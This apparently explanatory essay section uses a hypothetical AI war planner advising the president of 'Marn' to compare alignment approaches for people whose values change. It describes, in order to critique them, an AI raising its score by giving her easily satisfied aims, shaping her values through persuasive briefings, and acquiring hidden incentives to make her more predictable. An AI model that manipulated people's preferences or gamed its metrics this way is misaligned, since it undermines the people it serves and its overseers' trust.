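The planner could also give some weight to both aims. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and future selves. With equal weights, a month of work toward a settlement is worth (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 points to Marn's president, and a month of bombing is worth (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5. The settlement scores higher only if her March aim gets more than 75 percent of the weight. So a planner could still raise its score by giving her a new aim that is very easy to satisfy, because the high scores on that aim would dominate the average.

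### Serve what she would want on reflection

A sensible friend might tell the president to think longer before deciding. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a much more ambitious version of this advice, called coherent extrapolated volition. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes it as the idea that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and less confused, and had more time to deliberate.

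For Marn, the planner would estimate what the president would want if she had heard about the missiles in neutral language, seen an equally detailed plan for a settlement, and had a month to think. This is the most direct way to separate the effect of the briefing's new information from the effect of its persuasive presentation.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts this approach when someone's preferences change because she has learned something or thought harder. But it argues that the approach fails when her values themselves change, because neither the old nor the new values are then better informed. If the president has come to see Marn as the protector of the whole region, more facts about missiles may not show whether she is right.

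She might also reach different conclusions depending on how she reflects. She could end up wanting to weaken Keld if she first thinks about the missiles, or wanting a quick settlement if she first thinks about the soldiers who have died. In that case, a planner that chooses what she thinks about first would also be choosing her aim. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to imagine a hidden goal for the AI to discover.

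A more modest approach is to help her reflect instead of simulating where her reflection would lead. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide people through a dialogue about their values, and cites consumer research in which thinking about trade-offs made people's stated preferences more stable. But the wording of the questions matters too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), one rewording of the questions used to elicit preferences helped an AI learn a more accurate reward function, while another gave no consistent improvement.

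### Limit how the planner changes her

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI will inevitably influence what people want, and they propose to govern how it does so. They think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often. In their proposal, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create lasting conflict between her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
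- **Reflective endorsement:** she should still support what happened when she looks back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** it may change her preferences only so much and so fast, compared with some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third limit depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the president puts 10 percent of the weight on weakening Keld before the planner's briefing and 70 percent afterwards, but would have put 40 percent on it if human officers had told her about the missiles. The planner's briefing moves her 30 points further than a human briefing would have, and 60 points further than no briefing. With a limit of 40 points, it is acceptable by the first comparison but not by the second. Kanwal and Tran leave the limit and the baseline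 open, though they suggest that an AI tutor could be compared with a human one. By analogy, a planner could be compared with a good human staff.

Reflective endorsement offers less protection than it seems, because the person judges by the preferences she ends up with. If the briefing has fully converted Marn's president by September, she will endorse the bombing. Epistemic integrity would rule out a false report about missiles, but perhaps not a true report that makes the settlement look dull. The overall goal also suits war poorly, since a president can be content with a war that is terrible for her country.

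Empowerment gives the planner more practical guidance. Bombing now might end any chance of a settlement, while after waiting, the air force could still bomb the factories in June. So as long as the planner is unsure which aim she will keep, it should favor holding the dam and continuing to talk, unless Keld could finish its missiles by June, in which case waiting would also close off an option.

### Serve the office

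Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people with a stake in the matter agree on. They think companies already train AI partly this way, since raters usually judge whether a model's answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. In their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone values, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and lets a person's values change without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm others.

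A planner in this role would tell Marn's president that her stated aim had changed since March and that it had briefed her in between. It would give her an equally detailed plan for a settlement. If she still wanted to bomb the factories, it would plan the bombing, unless parliament had authorized a war only for the water. In that case it would tell her she needed parliament's approval first.

This approach spares the planner from deciding which version of the president is the real one. But the standards mostly cover how to advise her, and the planner still has to decide which plan to develop first when time is short. It also has to recognize manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues found hard to define. Professional standards for human staff officers haven't always kept presidents from receiving narrow lists of options. The president might also order the planner to stop mentioning the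 settlement, so someone has to decide whether she may change the standards.

### Leave the aims to people

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide decisions differently, into prediction and judgment. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a bridge will survive an attack. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome is worth. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, gives the example of a weather forecast. An AI can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet.

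Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command. They call defining the utility function, which scores outcomes, "the consummate act of judgment." They argue that human judgment becomes more valuable as AI makes prediction easier.

In 2020, saying that judgment should be left to humans was partly a claim about what AI could do. AI systems now draft courses of action for commanders, so governments would have to enforce a rule to keep them out of judgment. There is a good case for such a rule, because voters can remove a president who chooses a bad aim but not an AI planner.

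In Marn, the planner might forecast that six months of bombing would destroy 30 of the 40 factories but cut the chance of a settlement within a year from 40 percent to 15. The president would decide whether the bombing was worth it. But a forecast can change her aims too, and someone has to judge what to forecast. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect military personnel to make that judgment, which would return much of the influence over her aims to her human staff.

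Rewarding the planner for accuracy instead of approval would remove its incentive to please the president, but might create another. Tomašev and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that AI agents can acquire hidden incentives to make people more predictable. Factory losses are easier to forecast than what Keld's leader will sign, so a planner scored only on accuracy could raise its score by keeping the president interested in factories.
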